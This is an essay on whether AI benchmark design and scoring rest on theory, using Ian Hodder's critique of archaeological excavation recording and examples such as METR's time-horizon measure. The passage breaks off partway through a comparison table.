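# Is AI benchmark design free of theory? Ian Hodder's argument about excavation records, applied to choosing and scoring test items

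## What would it mean for an AI evaluation to be free of theory?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. They run a language model (a system that reads and writes text) on a few hundred questions, have a program mark the answers, and list the percentage correct in a table alongside the scores of rival models. Andrew Bean, who studies benchmarks at the University of Oxford, says in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* that benchmarks "underpin nearly all claims about advances in AI".

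A score may at first seem to be a record that comes before any theory. On this view, the model got 75 percent of the questions right, and anyone with the answers can check that. People apply theory only afterwards, when they argue about whether 75 percent makes the model clever, or fit to run a ferry company's help desk.

Official guidance sometimes divides the work along the same line. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), which Singapore's AI Safety Institute hosts on its website, covers neither how evaluators should build their own evaluations nor how anyone should interpret the results. (That may be no more than a way of keeping the document short. It doesn't commit its writers to the view that everything in between is free of theory.)

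Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators often present benchmark results as direct measurements of capability, but that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed something about what being capable consists of. Such an assumption counts as theory here, even if it is unwritten and much less ambitious than a theory of intelligence. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) uses "theory" for assumptions about what a capability consists of, which of its parts matter, and how performance on a test should carry over to the world outside.

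On the strictest reading, an evaluation would be free of theory if people with no opinion about the capability being tested could make every decision that goes into it.

### One question, from idea to percentage

Suppose a team wants to know how good language models are at practical reasoning. One of its questions is, "A ferry leaves at 7:10 and every 40 minutes after that. Mira reaches the dock at 9:00. How many minutes does she wait?" The ferries leave at 7:10, 7:50, 8:30 and 9:10, so she waits ten minutes. Test designers call each question or task in a benchmark an item.

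The team named a capability before anyone wrote the ferry question. A capability is what people say a system can do beyond the items they tested it on. The team chose "practical reasoning", but the question would have fitted "arithmetic" just as well.

Next the team chooses its tasks, which are short word problems with a single numerical answer. It could instead have told the model to buy Mira a ticket on a real ferry company's website, which some people would consider a far better test of practical reasoning. Assumptions about the capability can get in most easily when the team chooses tasks, decides which items to keep or drop, and scores the answers.

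The team writes 300 candidate items and reviews them. One reviewer objects that the ferry question never says the next boat has room for Mira, and a colleague replies that no sensible reader would be confused by that. The team also tries the candidates on three existing models, and all three answer the ferry question correctly. The team will drop the question if its policy is to remove items that every model passes, because such items can't be used to distinguish between models, but will keep it if the aim is to find out whether models have gaps in their everyday competence. Suppose the team keeps it and 199 others.

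To run the system, the team now has to choose the instructions, the number of attempts and whether the model may use a calculator. The answers then have to be marked. Suppose the model answers the ferry question with "She takes the 9:10 boat." A program that accepts only the exact answer "10" marks this wrong. A human marker might give the point because the model found the right boat, or withhold it because the answer was supposed to be in minutes.

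Last, the team averages. The program counted 150 of the 200 answers as correct, so the raw score, the unweighted number or percentage of items counted as correct, is 75 percent. If twelve of the fifty failures were of the "takes the 9:10 boat" kind, a more lenient marker would have reported 81 percent from the same outputs. (Averaging also treats every item as worth the same, which is an assumption too, if a quiet one.)

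Real benchmarks have the same parts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. The paper adds that the items in any benchmark are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items, just as one could write endless timetable problems about Mira.

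### The thing behind the score

The team can't observe practical reasoning directly, so it infers the reasoning from strings of text. Psychologists long ago faced the same problem with traits such as personality. They use the term "construct" for the unobserved attribute that a test is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces the formal notion to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and applies it to AI.

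In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of the evidence needed to interpret a benchmark score. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a web of expected relations, so scores on the ferry benchmark should rise and fall with scores on other reasoning tests and with success at real planning. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane require support for each step of the argument from the score to the team's claim. Denny Borsboom requires that practical reasoning exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben prefers the first account, but the choice matters less here because, on all three, the percentage alone doesn't establish what it means.

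Many AI benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78 percent of the papers defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Roughly three benchmarks in five therefore had either no definition or a disputed one. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to say what a rise in score from 75 to 81 represents, though this doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

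An observation is theory-laden when it depends on prior assumptions about what is observed. The French physicist Pierre Duhem wrote in 1913 that in physics experiments fact is "completely interpenetrated by theoretical interpretation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*). In 1958 the philosopher Norwood Hanson called seeing itself theory-laden, and in 1962 Thomas Kuhn argued that observers with different concepts don't see the same things. Kuhn cited experiments in which people who glimpsed a black four of hearts reported a red one.

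Duhem meant his remark only for physics, and he declined to follow admirers who had extended it to history and theology. So quoting him can't settle anything about benchmarks; someone has to examine how people make them.

A theory-laden measurement can still be a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a nurse who reads a patient's temperature off a thermometer. She relies on claims about how thermometers respond to heat, whether or not she has ever thought about them. Her reading would be worthless if those claims were false, but they are true, so it is fine. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because benchmarks measure abstract constructs indirectly and have no definite metric for them. That difference is real, but both kinds of instrument rest on theory, and the thermometer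 example suggests that the difference lies in how well the theory has been tested. Physicists have tested the theory behind thermometers very thoroughly, and hardly anyone has done the same for "practical reasoning".

### Three claims that people run together

"Observation is theory-laden" can mean several things, and people arguing about benchmarks tend to switch between these meanings, so it helps to name them separately.

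1. Dependence: every record depends on some prior interpretation.
2. Sensitivity: different reasonable interpretations change the results.
3. Deadlock: nothing can decide between the interpretations.

If dependence is false, evaluation can be fully free of theory. If dependence is true but sensitivity is false, theory is present but makes no difference, which for most purposes is just as good. Deadlock is the alarming claim because, if true, it would make a benchmark score a kind of opinion. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the next.

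A measurement can depend on theory without its result being sensitive to which theory the observer holds. In the eighteenth century Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier to test the quality of a gas by running a sample into a graduated tube over water, adding nitric oxide, and seeing how far the water level changed. Priestley believed the change showed the gas's content of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Lavoisier came to believe that it showed oxygen. Neither would have used the test without some theory of what the water level could measure. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on observation, Lavoisier reported the same levels as Priestley even after he had given up phlogiston.

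Two people who disagree completely about whether language models reason can run the ferry benchmark with the same program and both record 150 out of 200, so the score doesn't depend on their views about reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue, roughly correctly, that a benchmark score alone measures at best performance relative to a particular dataset and a particular learning problem, and that any larger scientific conclusion needs further assumptions. But hardly anyone quotes a benchmark score just to report how a model did on 200 particular questions.

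Sensitivity has to be shown separately, and in some cases there is plenty of evidence for it. The same encyclopedia entry describes American research on whether low-risk parents are safer giving birth at home or in hospital. Studies that find home births less safe typically count deaths of infants and of birthing parents, which are rare in both places, but leave out caesareans and episiotomies, which are fairly common in hospital. The researchers' decision about what counts as a harm, made before they had any results, tilted the results even though nobody misread a chart.

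Jo and Wilson found something similar for AI when they interpreted the outputs of seven openly available language models on eight tasks under four different theories of capability. Two of these theories treat a model as having separate skills. One attributed the models' poor film recommendations to weak social reasoning, because it included no other skill that could explain them. The other included world knowledge as a separate skill, attributed much of the poor performance to that, and gave the models markedly higher marks for social reasoning on the same answers.

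But the same experiment shows that results can be sensitive to the scoring method in some respects and not others. When Jo and Wilson compared plain average accuracy with a method that accounts for each question's difficulty, the two mostly ranked the models in the same order but gave different estimates of how able each model was. The choice of method may therefore not matter to a buyer who only wants to know which model came first, but it would matter to a scientist who wants to know how much better that model is.

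Disputes in which each side sees what it expects need not end in deadlock. In the 1920s, two laboratories disagreed about whether certain elements gave off particles under radioactive bombardment. Assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory watched a screen and reported faint flashes, but Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal conditions with an arrangement in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Everyone could accept that check, whatever they thought about the elements.

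Benchmark researchers have weaker checks of this sort, in which data can count against an interpretation of a score. BBQ is a set of questions meant to measure social bias. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks do than like the other bias benchmarks do, which suggests that BBQ may measure reasoning. People use HarmBench to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Treating its total score as a measure of one thing makes sense only if one attribute underlies the answers, but *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that no single dimension accounted for the responses in the pool it audited.

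These checks rest on assumptions too. To compare BBQ with "the reasoning benchmarks", somebody first had to sort benchmarks into groups, and some of those benchmarks may themselves be invalid, which is a reason to treat the BBQ finding as tentative. Testing can still make progress, though. Duhem held only that a failed prediction shows there is an error somewhere among the assumptions, without showing where. W. V. O. Quine made the further claim, decades later, that one can hold on to any statement by adjusting enough of the others. If a model fails the ferry question, the fault may lie in the model, the wording or the marking program. A single failure doesn't show which, but the team can reword the question and run it again.

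In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) asserts that every AI benchmark puts theoretical assumptions about its capability into practice. He argues that a field which builds systems to do well on its benchmarks gradually redefines the capability as whatever the benchmarks can detect. Although he is very pessimistic about benchmarks, he still accepts that evidence could decide between interpretations. He thinks people should reject his own method for deriving evaluation criteria if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well as those criteria do.

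### Why an archaeologist

Ian Hodder is a British archaeologist who from 1993 to 2018 directed the excavation of Çatalhöyük, a settlement in central Turkey some 9,000 years old. In *Developing a Reflexive Method in Archaeology*, he argues that excavators interpret a site as they dig it, "at the trowel's edge", so the record they hand on is never raw data. Hodder was writing about excavation, and the comparison with AI evaluation may hold at some steps and fail at others. It is a better comparison than most of the laboratory cases, since Priestley had only one tube and one water level to read. An excavator divides an unlabelled mound of earth into units and enters them in standard records, which people who never saw the trench later take as the data. A benchmark team does much the same with something as shapeless as practical reasoning. The two differ in at least one important way, because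 digging destroys the layer, whereas anyone who has the ferry question and the model's answer can mark it again under another rule.

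## What did Hodder argue about excavation records?

Hodder was attacking a rule of good excavation practice: describe first, interpret afterwards. Someone who follows it and finds a dark patch in the ground writes down its colour, its size and the stones in it, in words a colleague could check, and only then says that it was a rubbish pit. Hodder (1997), in *‘Always momentary, fluid and flexible’*, took issue with this in the journal *Antiquity*, citing Philip Barker's excavation manual of 1977 among others. He returned to the subject in a book in 1999 and in his chapter on reflexive method in 2000. ("Reflexive" is his word for excavation in which the team examines its own assumptions as it works.)

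The archaeologist Adrian Chadwick writes that British excavators of the 1970s and 1980s admitted that people on site are subjective, but still thought it essential to keep objective recording separate from subjective interpretation.

Excavators built the separation between measurement and interpretation into their recording forms. Earlier, a site's director and a few supervisors had kept the written record, mostly in notebooks and in notes on the drawings. Redevelopment in London, Winchester and other cities then exposed deposits too extensive and complex for this method. In 1975 London's Department of Urban Archaeology introduced what Chadwick calls the first single-context recording system. A context is a single deposit, cut or structure that excavators number and record as a unit. If someone in Roman London dug a pit and it slowly silted up, the hole is one context and the silt is another.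 Whoever digs a context also fills in its context sheet, a standard form with one part for measurable attributes and another for what the excavator thinks happened.

The stratigraphic matrix, a diagram that Edward Harris and others devised at Winchester in 1973, puts the contexts in order. Each context gets a box, and lines join it to the contexts immediately above and below. For a pit dug through a floor, the floor goes at the bottom, then the cut, then the silt that filled it. People who never saw the trench can work out the sequence from the boxes if lower means earlier, which it usually does. But Chadwick mentions silt that builds up inside a capped drain long after the drain was built, so that the later deposit lies under the earlier one.

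Surrey Archaeological Society's *Excavation Recording Manual* (2010) shows the kind of thing excavators have to write on such a form. They take the soil colour from a moist sample and describe it with words from a list. Stones that make up less than 5 percent of the soil are "rare", and those between 5 and 15 percent are "occasional". The form also has separate free-text boxes headed "Description" and "Interpretation". The rules for colour and stones make it more likely that two people looking at the same soil will write the same thing. Archaeological Research Services' *Recording Procedures* has a flow chart of tests for checking what a soil is made of, which serves the same purpose.

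But the Surrey form also requires the excavator to fill in a "Type" field with one term from a fixed list. This field is separate from the one for interpretation, yet the society concedes that filling it in "requires a certain amount of interpretation", which is an understatement. To write "stake-hole" rather than "post-hole", the excavator has to judge that somebody drove the timber into the ground instead of setting it in place. A "dump" is by definition a single deliberate deposit, so anyone who picks that term is making a claim about what somebody intended.

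### Deciding what something is before digging it

Hodder argues that interpretation starts even earlier than the form. His clearest example is sampling. Few teams can dig everything, so a director might plan to excavate 10 percent of the pits and 20 percent of the hearths. To follow the plan, the team has to decide which features are pits and which are hearths before digging them. In his 1999 book he put the difficulty more generally: "in practice we have to excavate without knowing what we are excavating."

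Suppose a site has 100 such features, and teams dig one in ten pits and one in five hearths. One team classifies 60 features as pits and 40 as hearths, so it digs six pits and eight hearths. Another team classifies twenty of those pits as hearths because they are shallow and slightly burnt. It now has 40 pits and 60 hearths, so it digs four pits and twelve hearths. The change in classification alone doubles each doubtful hollow's chance of being excavated, from one in ten to one in five.

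There is a decent reply to this, familiar from survey statistics. If the second team picks its features at random and records the original labels, it can correct for its own mistakes. Each "hearth" it digs stands for five, and each "pit" for ten. If four of the twelve "hearths" turn out to be pits, they stand for twenty pits. The four real pits stand for another forty, which makes sixty in total. The early guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. So Hodder is right that the plan depends on interpretation, but that interpretation need not distort the final count.

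The correction works only if someone writes down the first label as well as the final one, and if digging reveals what a feature really was. It also doesn't answer Hodder's further question of what happens when the team finds something the plan has no percentage for, such as a ritual hearth.

Digging raises a harder problem, because a mistake can destroy the evidence that would have revealed it. Hodder says that knowing how worn the pottery and bone in a floor are may help an excavator identify the floor. Without that information, the excavator may dig straight through it, and reweighting cannot restore what was lost.

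### What counts as one thing

In the laboratory, archaeologists usually sort finds into categories such as pottery, metal, bone, shell and stone tools, and send each to a different specialist. Hodder uses obsidian, a volcanic glass that people at Çatalhöyük exchanged, to challenge the idea that these categories are natural kinds. Archaeologists may find small pieces of obsidian under a microscope, as filler in the clay of a pot. Material that would go to the stone specialist as a loose flake then goes to the pottery specialist.

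How the chip is filed affects what people can later find out, even though nobody disputes that it is obsidian or that it is inside a pot. Someone who adds up the stone specialist's tables to learn how much obsidian reached the site will miss whatever the potters used. Hodder concludes that the categories are arbitrary, which seems too strong, since there are good reasons to study pots as pots. It would be enough to say that the categories suit some questions better than others, and that the person who sorted the tray may not have had the later question in mind.

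Hodder (1999), in *El Proceso Arqueologico*, the Spanish translation of his book's opening chapter, extends the point to whether a find enters the record at all. A team that washes soil through sieves and sorts the residue down to one millimetre will recover a range of tiny objects that a team without sieves will miss. Hodder goes so far as to say that these objects don't exist for the second team, though they are in the spoil heap and missing only from the record. A reader who compares the two sites' finds without asking about sieves may conclude that one settlement had many more small objects than the other.

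(The choice of sieve needn't come from a theory of the past. A director may use a coarse mesh because it is cheap. The theory comes in when somebody treats what the sieve caught as a fair picture of what was in the ground.)

Excavators also have to make choices about layers, even though the boundaries between them are really there in the soil. A rubbish heap can consist of very thin lenses of material, and Hodder points out that nobody can dig each one separately, so the excavator has to decide how many of them make one layer. The anthropologist Thomas Yarrow describes this process in *In Context*, based on six months he spent in a team of about twelve on a commercial dig in Norfolk. The team distinguished between "splitters", who made a new context out of every small difference in the soil, and "lumpers", who didn't. Colleagues treated which kind someone was as a clue to character, and some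 called splitters meticulous while others called them "anal".

Suppose that two excavators correctly count 18 pieces of pottery in the same heap. A splitter who divides the heap into nine contexts will record an average of two pieces per context, while a lumper who sees only two contexts will record an average of nine.

National habits can matter as much as temperament. Hodder describes British and Greek teams who worked side by side on a prehistoric mound in Turkey. The British dug and mapped one context at a time. The Greeks wanted a record of their own excavation process, so they kept a detailed daily journal and started new recording units every day. A Greek unit therefore depended partly on how much people had dug by evening, while a British unit was supposed to match a past event. Both teams were surprised at how different they were.

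Hodder also thinks that excavators' judgements depend on one another in a circle. At Çatalhöyük, archaeologists decide whether a building was a house or a shrine partly from the objects they find in it, but how they interpret those objects depends partly on which kind of building they think it was. Dating can be circular in the same way, since archaeologists sometimes use pottery to date a layer and sometimes use the layer's position to date the pottery.

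James Mellaart, who dug the site in the 1960s, thought that its famous wall paintings and sculptures came from a priestly quarter. Hodder thinks the evidence points to rituals that ordinary people carried out at home. A reader who already accepts Mellaart's view can label a carved figure temple equipment and then count it as further evidence for a temple.

A circle like this isn't vicious if something in it has support from outside. If archaeologists can show from wear or food residue that people cooked in a room every day, that finding doesn't depend on first calling the room a house. The danger is greatest when archaeologists interpret every object by the room's label. Hodder argues that they should keep their conclusions open to change, because revising one affects all the others. Sandoval García (2019), in *An epistemology of archaeological excavation*, finds this an accurate description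 of how people form hypotheses, but notes that philosophers had already studied the same back-and-forth in other empirical sciences.

### "The data are already interpreted by you"

Hodder credits part of the argument to visitors who came to Çatalhöyük on Goddess tours of Turkey. They included feminists, Goddess worshippers and women interested in the role of women in early times, and some took the site as evidence of an ancient matriarchy. The project planned to include alternative views in its displays, and the Goddess groups approved. But they told the archaeologists that "the data are already interpreted by you," so a bias would remain if archaeologists produced the data and everyone else could only interpret them.

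Hodder accepted this, and concluded that the project couldn't just hand over objective data to interested groups. He also concluded that people with other views should help construct the data, in the laboratory and the trench. The second conclusion needs more support, because one could agree that excavators interpret what they dig and still think the remedy is to train them better. To support wider participation, one also has to believe that outsiders would notice assumptions the professionals share, or that they have some right to take part. Hodder seems to believe both.

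Hodder still didn't think the visitors were right about the Goddess. He told them that he saw a set of beliefs in which both men and women played a role, and some of them walked out of his lectures. He also wrote that such groups sometimes make "claims that cannot be supported by any evidence". In his 1999 chapter he says that there are many right ways of doing archaeology and many wrong ones. In the terms of the previous section, he is committed to dependence and rejects deadlock, and his examples give some support to sensitivity.

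### What happens to doubts, and to a missing pit

In 1999 Hodder also criticized standard recording forms. Sandoval García quotes him as saying that archaeologists tend to record only what the form requires, and so leave out "worries, doubts, impressions, debates, inconsistencies". Someone who reads the form years later sees the answer but can't tell whether the excavators disagreed about it.

The Surrey form partly supports Hodder's argument. The society's instructions forbid an excavator who can't tell a pit from a post-hole to write "Pit/Post-hole?" under "Type". She has to choose "Pit" and put a question mark in a separate box. This records her doubt, but the record may not show that the alternative was a post-hole unless she mentions it elsewhere. The form does give her plenty of room to do so. It has a field for uncertain relationships between contexts and another for reliability, and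 the guidance on describing deposits and cuts asks for "a measure of your confidence".

Yarrow noticed a problem that a form's designer would find harder to prevent. When the site assistants in Norfolk were unsure what they had dug, they put their effort into describing it, deciding whether the hole was "ovoid" or "sub-ovoid" and whether the soil was "light brown sandy silt" or "mid-brown silty sand". A sheet full of exact terms can therefore mean that the excavator had no idea what the thing was, and a later reader could easily mistake the precision for confidence.

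Still, Hodder's complaint describes a tendency, not a law. Yarrow found that people left sections blank, drew diagrams on the back and sometimes wrote jokes. Sandoval García went through the original records of three projects, including the context sheets from a commercial dig in London, and found several kinds of interpretative and self-questioning remarks on the sheets, though they often fell below an adequate standard. Museum of London archaeologists have also defended their system by saying they designed it to link each interpretation to the description behind it. So the form makes it easy to leave out doubts, but whether that happens depends a good deal on who fills it in.

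Chadwick describes doubt over whether to record a burial pit that had almost entirely gone. In 1997, he was on a team at Çatalhöyük that excavated a later grave. Whoever dug it had completely cut away the earlier burial, then put some of the first skeleton's loose bones in with the second body and laid other parts, still partly joined together, on top. The excavators wanted the matrix to show this sequence, but little trace of the original pit survived, so they created "ghost" contexts to represent it.

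Chadwick expected some colleagues to object that this added interpretation to what many of them regard as an objective record. But leaving the ghosts out might not have been more neutral. The matrix would have shown one grave pit containing the remains of two people, and somebody reading only the diagram would naturally take it for a single burial, which the excavators had good reason to think was false.

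The objectors could fairly answer that if everyone understands that a matrix lists only what survives, a missing box doesn't imply that nothing happened. People can also apply a strict rule of this kind in the same way everywhere. But someone still had to decide that the matrix should show surviving deposits and not past events. Even the strict rule leaves room for argument, since "little trace" is not the same as none. Chadwick suggests including such contexts but marking them differently, or putting them on a separate matrix. That seems better than either of the alternatives, because a reader who distrusts the inference can remove it and one who accepts it doesn't have to work it out again.

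The excavators inferred the first burial from a displaced skeleton, most of which they had found. It was a good inference and one of the better-supported claims in the discussion.

### Was the target out of date?

Chadwick broadly agrees with Hodder but thinks he chose texts that were easy to criticise. Chadwick calls one of the manuals in the 1997 article, Martha Joukowsky's from 1980, "wildly idiosyncratic" at best and very dated in its methods. He adds that using Barker's 1977 book may look like "setting up a straw person to criticise".

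Chadwick also complains that Hodder overlooked earlier work. Max Adams had written in 1991 about the personal judgement involved in recording on site, and others had already called for including more voices and making interpretation more prominent. Developers now paid for much of British excavation, firms competed on price, and excavators worked on short contracts. Few of them had a long-running, well-funded research project in which to experiment. Chadwick says Hodder's proposals could seem "strangely remote" without some account of those conditions.

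The charge about earlier work looks right, but it affects only how much credit Hodder should get, not whether his argument is sound. The charge about dated manuals would matter more, because if excavators had given up the rule by 1997, Hodder would have had nothing to refute. But Chadwick himself says that virtually all context sheets then in use still divided description from interpretation, and he admits that the new sheet he was designing with colleagues in Sheffield did too. The Surrey form, from thirteen years later, has the same division.

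A better defence of the rule is that it doesn't require pure description. "Mid-brown silty sand" involves some judgement, but much less than "the place where they threw their rubbish", and a reader who rejects the second can still use the first. Hodder's examples count only against the stronger belief that everything on the description side of the form is free of interpretation and can be passed on as raw data, leaving all the interpreting to others.

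### The argument without the archaeology

How much the argument proves depends on what "interpretation" means. Sandoval García contrasts two archaeologists' views. Christopher Tilley holds that people interpret only when something puzzles them, as when they see an animal in the distance and can't tell whether it is a dog or a badger. Julian Thomas holds that every act of experience is interpretation, because perception is selective and background knowledge organises it. If Thomas is right, excavation records contain interpretation, but so do bus timetables and thermometer readings, so the argument shows nothing specific to excavation. Hodder sometimes uses the word in Thomas's broad sense, but his examples are more useful because each involves a specific decision that a competent person could have made differently.

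Put in a general form, the argument from those examples runs as follows.

1. Before or while they make a record, people have to decide what to treat as one unit, which units to examine, and which categories to put them in.
2. The material doesn't settle these decisions, so people rely partly on assumptions about what they are looking at.
3. Other competent people could have decided differently, and their record would then have had different contents.
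4. A reader who has only the finished record can't undo the decisions.

If all four hold, someone who passes on the record without comment also passes on its assumptions, and the lack of comment makes them harder to see.

The third and fourth steps can fail. Two teams may disagree about what a hollow is and still dig the same hollows, and a team that has kept its original labels can correct its estimate of the number of pits. So applying the argument to another field takes more than asserting that all observation is theory-laden. For a benchmark like the one with the ferry question, a critic would have to identify a particular decision, say what it assumes about practical reasoning, and find a reasonable alternative. The critic would then have to measure how far the alternative moves the score and check whether an outsider could reverse that change using the published material.

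## Does choosing the tasks presuppose a theory of the capability?

A benchmark team has to choose its tasks before it can mark or average anything. If it wants a fair share of each kind of reasoning, it must first sort tasks into kinds, much as excavators who want to dig a fixed share of the pits and hearths must decide which hollows are which before they dig. The benchmark team is worse off in one respect, because practical reasoning has no edges within which to count the tasks, whereas somebody can walk over a site and count the hollows.

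In statistics, a population is the full set of things that a sample stands for. A pollster who wants to know how a town will vote can draw names at random from the electoral register without a theory of voting, because the council has already made the list. To draw at random from the population of practical reasoning problems, the ferry team would need a list of them, and someone would have to decide whether it includes splitting a restaurant bill, or working out from a friend's tone that she wants to leave a party. People who disagree about whether the party example belongs on the list probably disagree about what practical reasoning is.

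"Software tasks" sounds more definite, but it has the same problem. Some of a software engineer's most useful work is persuading a colleague not to build something, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as a software task.

*The Benchmark Trap* describes a procedure from Wallach and colleagues for testing terms like "mathematical ability", which people use in several senses. Evaluators should first settle on one clear definition for a stated purpose, and only then design the test and check it against that definition. An engineer who needs accurate sums in an application and a cognitive scientist who compares models with people could settle on different definitions, and would then presumably want different tasks. This is good advice, but evaluators who follow it still rely on a theory to choose the tasks, one they have written down beforehand.

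### How benchmark authors pick their items

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of what people do in practice. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". A language model screened those down to 522. The 29 experts then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into a shorter list of options.

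Unlike a benchmark team, the reviewers had a list to start from, but they still had to interpret what they read. When two people independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore rough. They also leave out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Only 17 percent of the papers used any random sampling, which means defining a space of tasks and drawing from it blindly. More than half used "targeted" sampling at least in part, picking items deliberately from a defined space. About 12 percent relied entirely on convenience samples, taken from whatever datasets were within reach. The paper is inconsistent about how many used any convenience samples, giving 27 percent in one passage and about 39 percent in another.

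A convenience sample carries the assumptions of whoever made the source. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a team that borrows the questions gets only problems with easy arithmetic. *The Benchmark Trap* reports a similar slant in a study of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places. Anyone who reads a score on those datasets as a measure of knowledge about the world is treating the questions as a fair sample of that knowledge, even if the people who compiled the questions didn't believe that Western facts matter most.

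Only 53 percent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what its authors said it measured. About a third compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject, and slightly fewer compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Readers therefore often have no way to tell whether the items were chosen well, though these figures don't show that they were chosen badly.

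### Measuring machines in human hours

A careful benchmark is a fairer test of the argument than an average one. METR, a research nonprofit, publishes a measure called the time horizon and explains its method in unusual detail. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the system has an even chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks from three collections.

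- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering problems of eight hours each.
- METR's staff wrote 66 very short tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, so that they could measure early models like GPT-2.

METR aimed to capture skills that research or software engineering requires, so somebody had to have a view about which skills those are. The strengths of current models also influenced the choice. Most HCAST tasks need no images, because these models are better with text.

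METR also wanted tasks that a program can mark and that an engineer who has never seen the project can do from the instructions. Both requirements are sensible, since they keep the comparison between people and machines fair and the marking easy. But anyone who reads the result as a measure of engineering ability has to assume that skill at such tasks carries over to work that meets neither requirement. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely come with automatic scoring, and often involve other people, scarce resources, changing conditions or mistakes that can't be undone.

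METR then measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long. For 21 of the original tasks, METR had no timings and relied on researchers' estimates.

The assumption here is that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines. This holds up fairly well across METR's tasks, where the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the models' average success rate, but less well for single tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed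 on another third. Something other than length was separating those tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) adds that AI systems can fail at simple spatial puzzles, yet quickly do some things that would take people an extremely long time. A suite with more spatial puzzles would presumably give shorter horizons.

It also matters whose time METR uses. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories to the code's maintainers and to outside contractors. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The models failed it in all of about 30 runs, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but could be expected for a 93-minute one. METR uses contractor time, so it advises readers on its website to think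 of a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project.

### The curve and the halfway point

METR then fits a curve for each system, using this formula:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the system's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. So when a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent.

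METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6. With base-2 logarithms, a system with a one-hour horizon should then complete 77 percent of 15-minute tasks, 65 percent of half-hour tasks, 35 percent of two-hour tasks and 23 percent of four-hour tasks.

According to this formula, doubling a task's length always lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether the task grows from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a curve whose shape depended on the data, instead of a straight line. Difficulty for the systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost as METR had assumed outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30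 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The curve also predicted results left out of the fitting better than the straight line did.

Part of the reason may be how people spent their time. METR's staff watched 50 recordings of contractors and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time may have little to do with how hard the task is for a machine.

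The 50 percent point is a convention, and the choice affects how capable each system appears. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent and only 15 minutes at 80 percent, so the longer figure would badly mislead a company that needs reliable work. But the choice hardly affects how fast the systems seem to be improving. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every 207 days at 50 percent and every 204 days at 80 percent.

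### What happened when METR changed the tasks

In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks and estimated the models' horizons again, which gave its critics something close to an experiment. METR (2026) removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53 of the others, for a total of 228. It also moved to new testing software, but attributed most of the changes in the estimates to the tasks and to random noise between runs. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old tasks. These are the two sets of estimates, in minutes, for seven of them.

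| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
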